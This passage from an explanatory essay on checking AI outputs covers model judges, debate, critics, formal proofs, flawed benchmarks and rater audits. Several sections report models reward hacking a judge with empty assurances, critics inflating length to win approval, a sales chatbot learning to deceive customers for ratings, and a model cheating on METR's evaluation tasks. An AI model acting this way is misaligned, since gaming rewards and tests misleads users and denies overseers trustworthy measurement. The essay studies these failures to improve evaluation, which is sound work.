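So training on examples and preferences doesn't seem to have made these judges favour predictable writing much more. They may have favoured it somewhat already, because OLMo-2's judge slightly preferred predictable stories before this training. That would be consistent with the results of Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished models with people. The new experiment had no human votes on the 200 pairs, so it can't show whether the judges favoured predictable stories more than people do. It also doesn't test self-preference, since no judge rated stories from its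 own model family.

The researchers also tested the judges' competence by pairing stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which text was better, every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was "more creative", the two untrained judges chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but the five trained judges did so only 13% to 48% of the time. Most of these five tended to choose whichever text came first. One of Zephyr's judges chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual".

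A developer could easily miss this, because on real pairs of stories the same judges gave varied answers that looked reasonable. The judges were also poor at noticing when a story answered a different prompt, even when asked which story was better. Their accuracy was between 50% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%.

The study used only ten story prompts and small models, so larger judges may behave differently. The researchers tried to create pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. Asking a model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Making its word choices more random did, but some of the stories then contradicted themselves. One described a map that showed a river, then asked how the river could be missing from the map. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one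 in six. A judge with the same preference might therefore often be right. A fair test would need unpredictable stories that still make sense, perhaps written by people.

### When a model trains against its judge

A judge that works well on ordinary answers can fail once a model is trained to score well with it. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems with no answer key. The model judged its own solutions by answering "Is the answer correct?", and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with an answer key.

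When the researchers then kept training, the reward went on rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different judge models made the reward steadier, but accuracy still collapsed because the model being trained found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

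Giving the judge a few known answers largely prevented the collapse. When the judge could see the correct answer to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's idea of correctness.

The logarithm may also help explain why so few were enough. An empty assurance that raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward. But a judge that can see the right answer might give a wrong one only a 1 in 10,000 probability of "Yes", which makes the reward −9.2. If this happens on 1% of problems, it lowers the average reward by about 0.09, nearly cancelling the gain. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. For essays and stories, developers would first need some trusted judgements to use in place of an answer key.

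### Critics that help the judge

A model can also help a rater by pointing out possible errors. Studies in 2022 and 2024 found that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics, but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

A critique can change a rater's mind without giving them any useful information. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are shallow, and a rater working alone rejects 12 of these and none of the good ones. A critic then objects persuasively to every answer, and the rater rejects half of the answers they would have accepted, both shallow and good. They now reject 21 of the 30 shallow answers, so the detection rate rises from 40% to 70%, but they also reject 35 of the 70 good answers. A developer who tested the critic only on shallow answers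 would think it worked very well, because the test would not show the good answers being rejected.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on both right and wrong answers, though the judges were models rather than people. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In some runs, the judge also read comments from a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution.

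In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the critic lowered the judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic had no measurable effect in the other two.

The critics that helped were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked their critiques. For example, a critic might give an input meant to make a program fail, and the judge can work through the code to see whether it does. In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. These judges checked the solutions less often when they had a critique to read.

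One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judge. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions before relying on a critic.

### Debate in front of a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise advanced AI. Two models defend opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Early results were mixed, and in 2022 short debates didn't help people answer questions about a passage. Later experiments had more success when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. The benefit was smaller or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters, so some of the gains with hidden texts may have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge.

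*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people across several versions of the task. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a debate, one copy of the model argued for each statement. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one copy argued for one statement, whether or not it was true, and participants could question the model.

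Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant improvement, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Participants started so low because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic. The final 57.6% is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With around a hundred people in each condition, chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between the two final figures, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. The experiment is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence that debate works better than a single adviser than the separate before-and-after results suggest.

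Combining people's votes after the debate worked better. Majority voting by small groups raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving confident people's votes more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting amplifies the majority view, and it helped here because the debates had brought the average participant's accuracy above 50%. Discussing the question in groups after the debate did not improve accuracy.

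Model judges had less consistent results. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall wasn't quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges switched to the majority verdict more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in panels of different models, which is another reason to want judges that make different mistakes.

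Other work with people is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which several kinds of assistance gave human judges no overall advantage, at least when the model they consulted was already very accurate. Such a model is usually right when it can give its own answer, so it is much harder to improve on than one that has to defend a false statement half the time.

Experiments also differ in what the judge can check. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles that the debaters could cite. They could notice a contradiction or a weak reply, but not a misquoted article. A debater who gives a false reference might then do as well as one who gives a real one, unless the opponent exposes the false one and the judge believes the opponent.

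Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested debate during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve maths problems for the approval of a weaker model judge, with and without a critic. Without the critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without it. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%.

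But this worked only with a limit on the length of the critiques. The critic was also trained to win the judge's approval, and in early runs without a limit it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. The researchers stopped this by penalising critiques over a set limit of at most 150 words, which made the critiques somewhat less clear. So a critic meant to protect a judge from being misled by another model can itself learn to exploit the judge's liking for polish.

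Maths and code suit this kind of help because a judge can often test a specific objection. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to work that a program can't check. If raters like a shallow answer's style and a critic calls it "generic", they can accept that only by trusting the critic's taste, which may be no better than their own. A critic could instead point out that an answer about tax never specifies which year's rules it uses, which any rater can confirm by rereading it. To demonstrate sameness, it could show the rater nine other answers that use the same metaphor.

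## Which references are harder to corrupt?

An outcome reference compares the output with something that happens, such as a test passing, a proof passing a checker or a predicted event occurring, rather than with anyone's impression of the output. A confident tone can't make a false proof pass the checker. Even a few known answers can help. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, they kept a model judge stable during training.

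People still have to choose the outcome and build the system that records it. Yang and colleagues note that signals from running code, checking proofs or playing games may depend on references, rules and environments that people made. An outcome reference can therefore fail if its designers leave something out or a model finds an unintended way to produce the outcome.

### Carrying out the idea

Research ideas are hard to judge because nobody knows yet whether they will work. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by 49 language-technology researchers and others by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another 55 researchers and 24 of the idea writers reviewed them without knowing the source. They gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.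 Differences in wording are unlikely to explain this result, because a language model had rewritten every idea in the same style before the review.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) but barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10). They agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers, Si, Hashimoto and Yang, tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 participants, also researchers, an idea within their preferred topics, 19 from people and 24 from the agent. The participants spent an average of about 100 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and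 code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for these 43 ideas.

| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | Agent's ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the agent's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The agent's ideas also ended up with lower average scores, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the agent's ideas relative to the human ones, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

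The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, and one praised an agent's idea on the condition that "the experiments are successful and thorough". Those who reviewed the work afterwards could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

Poor execution is another possible explanation. People spent fewer hours on the agent's ideas (an average of 94, compared with 113), although reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. In six of the agent's projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding these projects didn't change the main result.

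People still rated the finished work, but executing the ideas gave them facts they had previously had to guess. A stricter version would define success in advance, such as beating an existing method by a certain margin, and then record whether each idea achieved it. That would keep reviewers' taste out of the verdict on effectiveness, but it couldn't settle whether an idea was novel or worth pursuing.

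Execution is also expensive. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review of an unexecuted idea, but about $2,600, including a completion bonus, to someone who spent 100 hours executing one. The studies covered only prompting projects that one person could finish in three months, so they can't show whether reviewers make similar mistakes about larger research programmes.

### Felt speed and measured speed

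People can also misjudge whether a tool helped them, even after using it for hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

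Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, and after the study they believed it had cut it to 80. According to the times they recorded, AI had increased it to 119. The confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%.

The programmers recorded these times themselves, so the measurement wasn't fully independent of them. But recording how long a task took is easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Random assignment provided that comparison. If their enthusiasm had distorted the records, we'd expect work with AI to look faster than it was.

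Choosing the tasks in advance mattered too. Some earlier studies measured output by lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can increase both without doing more useful work, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Time on a fixed task is harder to distort, although it misses some things programmers might value, such as better documentation.

The result applies to tools from early 2025, and METR had much more trouble repeating the measurement later. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

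METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

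Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of AI's measured effect. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI reduces half of them to two hours and the other half to nine, saving 45% of the time. If the programmer withholds 30 of the two-hour tasks, the remaining 70 take an average of seven hours with AI, and the trial shows a saving of only 30%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial.

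METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop programmers from withholding the ones they least want to do by hand, but the results might then apply less well to their ordinary work.

### Checking a proof

In mathematics, a proof checker leaves much less room for persuasion than a human rater does. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The author's reputation and the elegance of the prose don't affect the check. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, unless the checking software has a fault.

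Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a reader needs to know whether any gaps remain. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, produced the solutions. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten Lean proofs contained no "sorry".

People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction on them stops there, so Lean will accept a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. The proof is correct under Lean's definition, but someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will misunderstand the result. An author might also include assumptions that can never all be true together, and any conclusion would then follow from them. *AI for Mathematics*, a digest of work from 2025 and 2026, calls the human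 check of a formal statement's meaning "semantic review".

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. If the same model translates the statement of a problem, it could repeat its own misreading in the translation. Lean would accept the proof, which would match the model's written argument, but both would prove the wrong statement. An expert can catch this by comparing the formal statement with the original problem, without checking the whole proof. The manuscript for these ten results is 249 pages long, while the statements and the definitions they depend on should be far shorter.

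A successful check also doesn't measure how often a model fails. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. The ten proofs would be equally valid whether the model had tried ten problems or a thousand, but its success rate would be very different.

Many proofs aren't written in Lean. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on ten research-level problems that required long arguments in specialised fields, and says the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review. Checking an unformalised proof therefore depends on experts, with the limits described earlier. Even a formal proof can't show whether a theorem is interesting or whether its proof helps anyone understand the subject.

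### Tests that people wrote

Software tests are easier to write than formal proofs, but they guarantee much less. A test runs a program on particular inputs and checks the results, so a faulty program passes if its results on those inputs are correct. Raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted faulty programs for this reason. A correct program can also fail a test that checks for something the task didn't require.

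The history of SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of AI programming, includes both kinds of trouble. In each of its 500 problems, a model must fix a reported fault in real software. The model passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests, including those written for the original human fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by asking experts to screen 1,699 problems from an earlier version, with three experts reviewing each.

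The screening missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). The auditors chose problems that a model struggled with, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole set of 500. But even if every other problem were sound, 16% of the set would be flawed.

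About a third of the audited problems had tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a programmer could solve the problem and still fail for choosing another name. A further 19% had tests that checked for features the description didn't mention.

A model that had seen the original fix could have learned the unstated requirements from it. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a required setting that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the problem. The tests and the model's memory came from the same source, so the model got credit for remembering a detail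 and would outscore an equally good programmer without that memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers identified 249 (34.1%).

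Leading models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least 7.7 points on broken tasks, or at least 14.4 if the engineers' higher count is right. Some of those passes may still have been good fixes. Others may have been incomplete, because the engineers judged the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks to be weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass.

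Tests can also fail because a model finds a way around the task. METR summarises a model's ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

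| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same attempts. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measure of Sol's ability.

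If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model completes a task legitimately on its first try, though the model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on properly. Counting cheating as success instead measures how often the model can pass the tests by any means. Software runs the tests, but someone still has to decide which attempts are cheating, so the result depends partly on human judgement.

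### Waiting for the event

A forecast can sound persuasive when someone makes it, but the event will later show whether it was any good. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster writes confident essays and gives every event a 90% chance, while another writes hesitant ones and gives every event 60%. If 60% of the events happen, the confident forecaster's average score is 0.33 and the hesitant forecaster's is 0.24. A reader might prefer the confident essays, but the score depends only on the forecasts and outcomes. Forecasters also have no reason to exaggerate, because if an event really has a 60%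 chance, a forecast of 60% gives the best average score.

Events can reveal an error that whole groups of experts share. Becker and colleagues asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result of the programming trial. On average, the economists expected AI to shorten the work by 39%, and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. The programmers had also expected it to save time, so all three groups were wrong in the same direction. METR's later data doesn't make these forecasts correct, because the experts were predicting the result of that particular trial.

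A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's general ability, though. In the invented example, the two forecasters would need to answer about 40 unrelated questions before the expected difference between their average scores was twice its standard error. Questions that all depend on the same election or stock market provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. Forecasters also need to answer the same questions, since someone who picks only near-certain events can get an excellent score without knowing much.

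Some forecasting questions are worded so that a person still has to judge the answer. For "Will AI be as good as a doctor by 2030?", someone must decide what counts as good, and a fluent model might influence that decision. "Will this drug get regulatory approval by 2030?" has a clearer answer, but a developer may have to wait years for it, and by then the model that made the forecast will probably be out of date. Forecasts also can't be used to score a poem or an explanation of something that has already happened.

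### Ratings after the consequences

Advice often has consequences that a rater can't see when choosing a score. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) suggests showing raters the outcome before they give a rating. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that one of the shop's models has it. The customer may rate the conversation highly, buy the television, and lower the rating after finding out the truth. The chatbot gains from raising the customer's expectations if its reward is based on the first rating, but the lie no longer helps if the reward is based on the later one.

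Waiting for thousands of real purchases would take too long, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. One language model acted as the customer, predicted the consequences of each purchase and rated the conversation. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

They then had 200 people try the two chatbots across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the conversation once after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The researchers also calculated each person's true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the person paid.

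| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1 to 5) | Second rating (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings hardly differed, so a developer who collected only those would have thought the chatbots equally good. On average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing.

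First ratings rose and fell with true utility for the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but showed no significant relationship with it for the other chatbot. People could apparently judge the conversation reasonably well when the chatbot hadn't learned to win their immediate approval.

The second rating reflects only what the person has found out. If two televisions meet the requirement, one for $500 and one for $1,000, someone who buys the expensive one and learns only that it's suitable may be delighted, although their true utility is 0.5. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they couldn't discover that they had missed a good product. Outside an experiment, luck also affects the rating, because results don't always match the quality of the advice.

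Simulated outcomes introduce another risk, because the chatbot and the simulation can share a factual error. If both wrongly treat a medicine as safe with alcohol, the simulated patient will recover and praise the advice. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead, provided the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. That seems right, but removing the incentive doesn't correct a shared error. In the shopping experiment, the researchers had a table of each product's true features, which made such errors much easier to avoid.

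Real follow-up ratings would catch some of these mistakes, although people who had a bad experience may reply at a different rate from others. The method works best when advice leads to a decision with a visible result, since the reader of a shallow essay, for example, may never find out what it left out.

### Comparing the references

These references have different weaknesses, so a developer can often use one to check another. For example, an engineer can read a sample of the programs that passed tests, or a researcher can compare people's sense of progress with recorded times. Some work, including most creative writing, has no outcome that can show how good it is, so developers have to rely on indirect checks such as planting known flaws or counting repeated phrases across many texts.

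| Reference | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Known way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an idea | Whether a proposal works in practice | Weeks or months | High | Weak execution; people still rate the result |
| Timed trial | Speed on comparable tasks | Weeks or months | High | People avoid the condition they dislike |
| Formal proof | Whether a stated theorem follows from its assumptions | Short once the proof is formal | Low to check, often high to formalise | The formal statement has the wrong meaning |
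| Software tests | Behaviour on the inputs tested | Usually short | Low to run, high to write well | Tests reject good fixes, accept bad ones or reward cheating |
| Resolved forecasts | Claims about clearly defined future events | Days to years | Low per forecast, but many needed | Vague questions, luck and selective answering |
| Ratings after real consequences | Advice with visible results | Days to months | Moderate | Missing replies, luck and results the person never sees |
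| Ratings after simulated consequences | Decisions whose results a model can predict | Short | Low | The simulation repeats the adviser's false beliefs |

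## How can ratings be checked when no outcome settles the matter?

No test or future event will show whether an essay is shallow, but developers can check the people who rate it. Developers can plant a known flaw in an answer and see which raters notice, or change only the answer's style and see whether its score moves. They can also have a better-informed group re-judge a sample, or count how often the outputs repeat one another instead of asking for opinions.

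### Planting known flaws

The developer starts with sound answers and adds a flaw to some of them, such as a wrong figure, a missing exception or a fluent paragraph that adds nothing. The developer writes a plain and a polished version of each flawed answer and shows each rater only one of them. These answers are mixed with unedited ones in the raters' ordinary work, and the developer then calculates the detection rate separately for plain and polished text. With 100 flaws in each style, raters like those in the invented example would catch about 90 in plain text and 40 in polished text, and the margin of error on the 50-point gap would be about 11 points.

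Researchers planted errors to test human reviewers long before language models. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major planted errors, and reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Short training courses made little difference. Reviewers who didn't reject a paper found fewer errors, and fewer than 40% of them noticed biased randomisation, the error reviewers found most often. A favourable review was therefore weak evidence that a paper was sound.

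Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 programmers review them. Programmers who worked without help found a median of half the issues. Those who started from a review by ChatGPT also found half, and mostly looked at the lines ChatGPT had commented on. When the starting review listed every planted issue, programmers usually reported them all. But average confidence did not differ significantly across the three conditions (3.5, 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5). Confidence ratings alone would not have shown that reviewers were missing half the issues in two of them.

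Neither study compared plain and polished text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people recognised fewer errors in chatbot answers as the answers became more fluent and plausible. This is a good reason to measure plain and polished text separately.

The unedited answers matter as much as the flawed ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 language models review code for computer hardware. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, so it would look excellent in a test that contained only flawed designs. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the fault in only 41%, so raters should also have to say what is wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) sensibly uses one clean copy of each paper and spreads 12 errors across three other copies, so that no copy contains an unrealistic number.

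Planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. When Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs, which other language models had made while writing code, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. This may be because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, whereas a natural one sits in code that a model generated to look right.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found a difference in the opposite direction at OpenAI. They paid programmers to hide bugs in ChatGPT's code and asked them to check that a model critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than natural ones. But the comparison included only natural bugs that someone had already caught, so it left out the ones that people miss.

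The detection rate for planted flaws is only a rough guide to the rate for natural ones. The difference in detection rates between plain and polished text is more reliable if the same flaws appear in both. Someone also has to confirm that each planted flaw is a real flaw. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators agreed that 88% of the edits meant to damage a paper's reasoning had done so. If the other 12% were harmless, a perfect reviewer would seem to miss 12% of the flaws.

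Missing content deserves particular attention because shallow answers fail mainly by leaving things out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. Litvak didn't test people on the same papers, so we don't know whether human reviewers would have caught those seven.

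This method can't reveal a fault that the developer doesn't recognise as one. A developer who shares the raters' liking for familiar phrasing is unlikely to think of planting a cliché.

### Swapping the style

A style swap measures how much polish affects a score. The developer writes the same content in two styles, has someone confirm that the content matches, and randomly assigns each rater one version. Unlike the statistical style control described earlier, this can show that style caused a difference in scores. Including both strong and weak answers also shows whether polish hides weaknesses from raters.

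A small experiment could use 60 questions. For each one, the developer prepares a strong answer and a weak answer, each in a plain and a polished version, which makes 240 texts. Sixty raters each score 20 texts from 1 to 10, with five texts of each kind and no question repeated. The texts are divided so that each one receives five scores.

If scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 2, and the effect of polish has a standard deviation of 1 across questions, the estimated average effect has a margin of error of about a third of a point. The experiment then has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of half a point. More raters wouldn't reduce the variation between questions, so a developer who wants more precision should add questions too.

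The averages might look like this:

| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong answers | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Weak answers | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |

In these invented results, polishing an answer raises its score by 1.25 points on average. But it helps weak answers four times as much as strong ones, so the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.5 points to 1. Raters are therefore worse at telling strong answers from weak ones when the text is polished, which the average effect alone wouldn't show.

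The hardest part is changing the style without changing the content. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that language models asked to polish a review often added new material when the prompt included the paper under review, set a generous word limit or lacked an instruction to preserve the content. A subtler problem, described in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), is that a model's rewriting can change how certain a scientific claim sounds. If "may cause" becomes "causes", the claim has changed, and a rater who gives the two versions different scores may be right.

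Software can catch some of these changes. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a program that rejects a rewritten answer if it shares too few words with the original or, in some subjects, changes a number. But an answer that changes "may cause" to "causes" would probably pass both checks, so a person still needs to compare the versions.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, suggest a way to cancel some of the unwanted changes a model makes when it rewrites an answer. The model rewrites a plain answer in a polished style, then rewrites the polished version in a plain style. The comparison uses only the two rewrites. If the model corrects typos every time it rewrites, both versions will have the corrections, so the corrections can't explain a difference in score. This works only if the model makes much the same unwanted changes in both directions. Reber and colleagues tested the method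 on reward models, not on people.

Comparing models' preferences with people's can miss a bias that both share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) made this comparison using pairs of answers created by exaggerating one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness. These figures treat the human majority as correct, so a shared bias would count as agreement. A developer could look for such a bias by using the same pairs and counting how often people choose the exaggerated version.

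Style swaps don't detect errors that raters miss in every style. If no rater knows that a recommended dose is wrong, the plain and polished versions of the answer may get the same high score.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit can find faults that nobody thought to plant. Raters first judge every answer quickly. The developer then draws a random sample and has it judged again in a slower process that uses better information and hides the first verdicts. The sample must include answers that the raters passed, because an audit of only flagged answers can't find the faults they missed.

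Statisticians call this double sampling. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version for combining a small set of trusted labels with many predictions from a model. The same calculation works when the cheap labels come from people:

corrected share = share flagged among all answers + (share found faulty in the audit − share flagged in the audit)

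Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and flag 15% as shallow. The developer audits 100 of them and finds 30 shallow answers, while the raters had flagged 15 of the same 100. The corrected share is 15% + (30% − 15%) = 30%.

If the raters' 15 flags in the audit were all correct, the margin of error is about 7 points. The audit alone would also give an estimate of 30%, but with a margin of about 9 points, and it would need roughly 150 answers to get the margin down to 7. Using the cheap ratings as well therefore narrows the margin as much as auditing about 50 more answers would. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing an audit's size, and warns that treating cheap labels as trusted leads people to collect too little data. In this example, a margin of 5 points would require auditing more than 200 answers.

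The correction works even when the cheap ratings are poor, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, but poor ratings may not make the estimate more precise and can even make it less precise. If only 5 of the raters' 15 flags had been correct, the corrected estimate would still be 30%, but its margin would be about 11 points, wider than the audit's own. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the cheap ratings. If they contain almost no useful information, the calculation relies almost entirely on the audit.

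An audit's correction applies only to the batch audited, so each new version of the model needs its own audit. In the invented example of a false improvement, the true share was 30% both before and after training. An audit before training would have added 6 points to the raters' 24%, but adding the same 6 points to their 15% after training would give only 21%.

The calculation also treats the auditors as correct. If they like the same polished answers as the raters and miss the same 15 faults, they will find only 15 shallow answers. The correction will be zero, and the developer will report 15% with a margin of only 2 points. If the auditors catch about half of the faults that the raters missed, the estimate will be about 22%.

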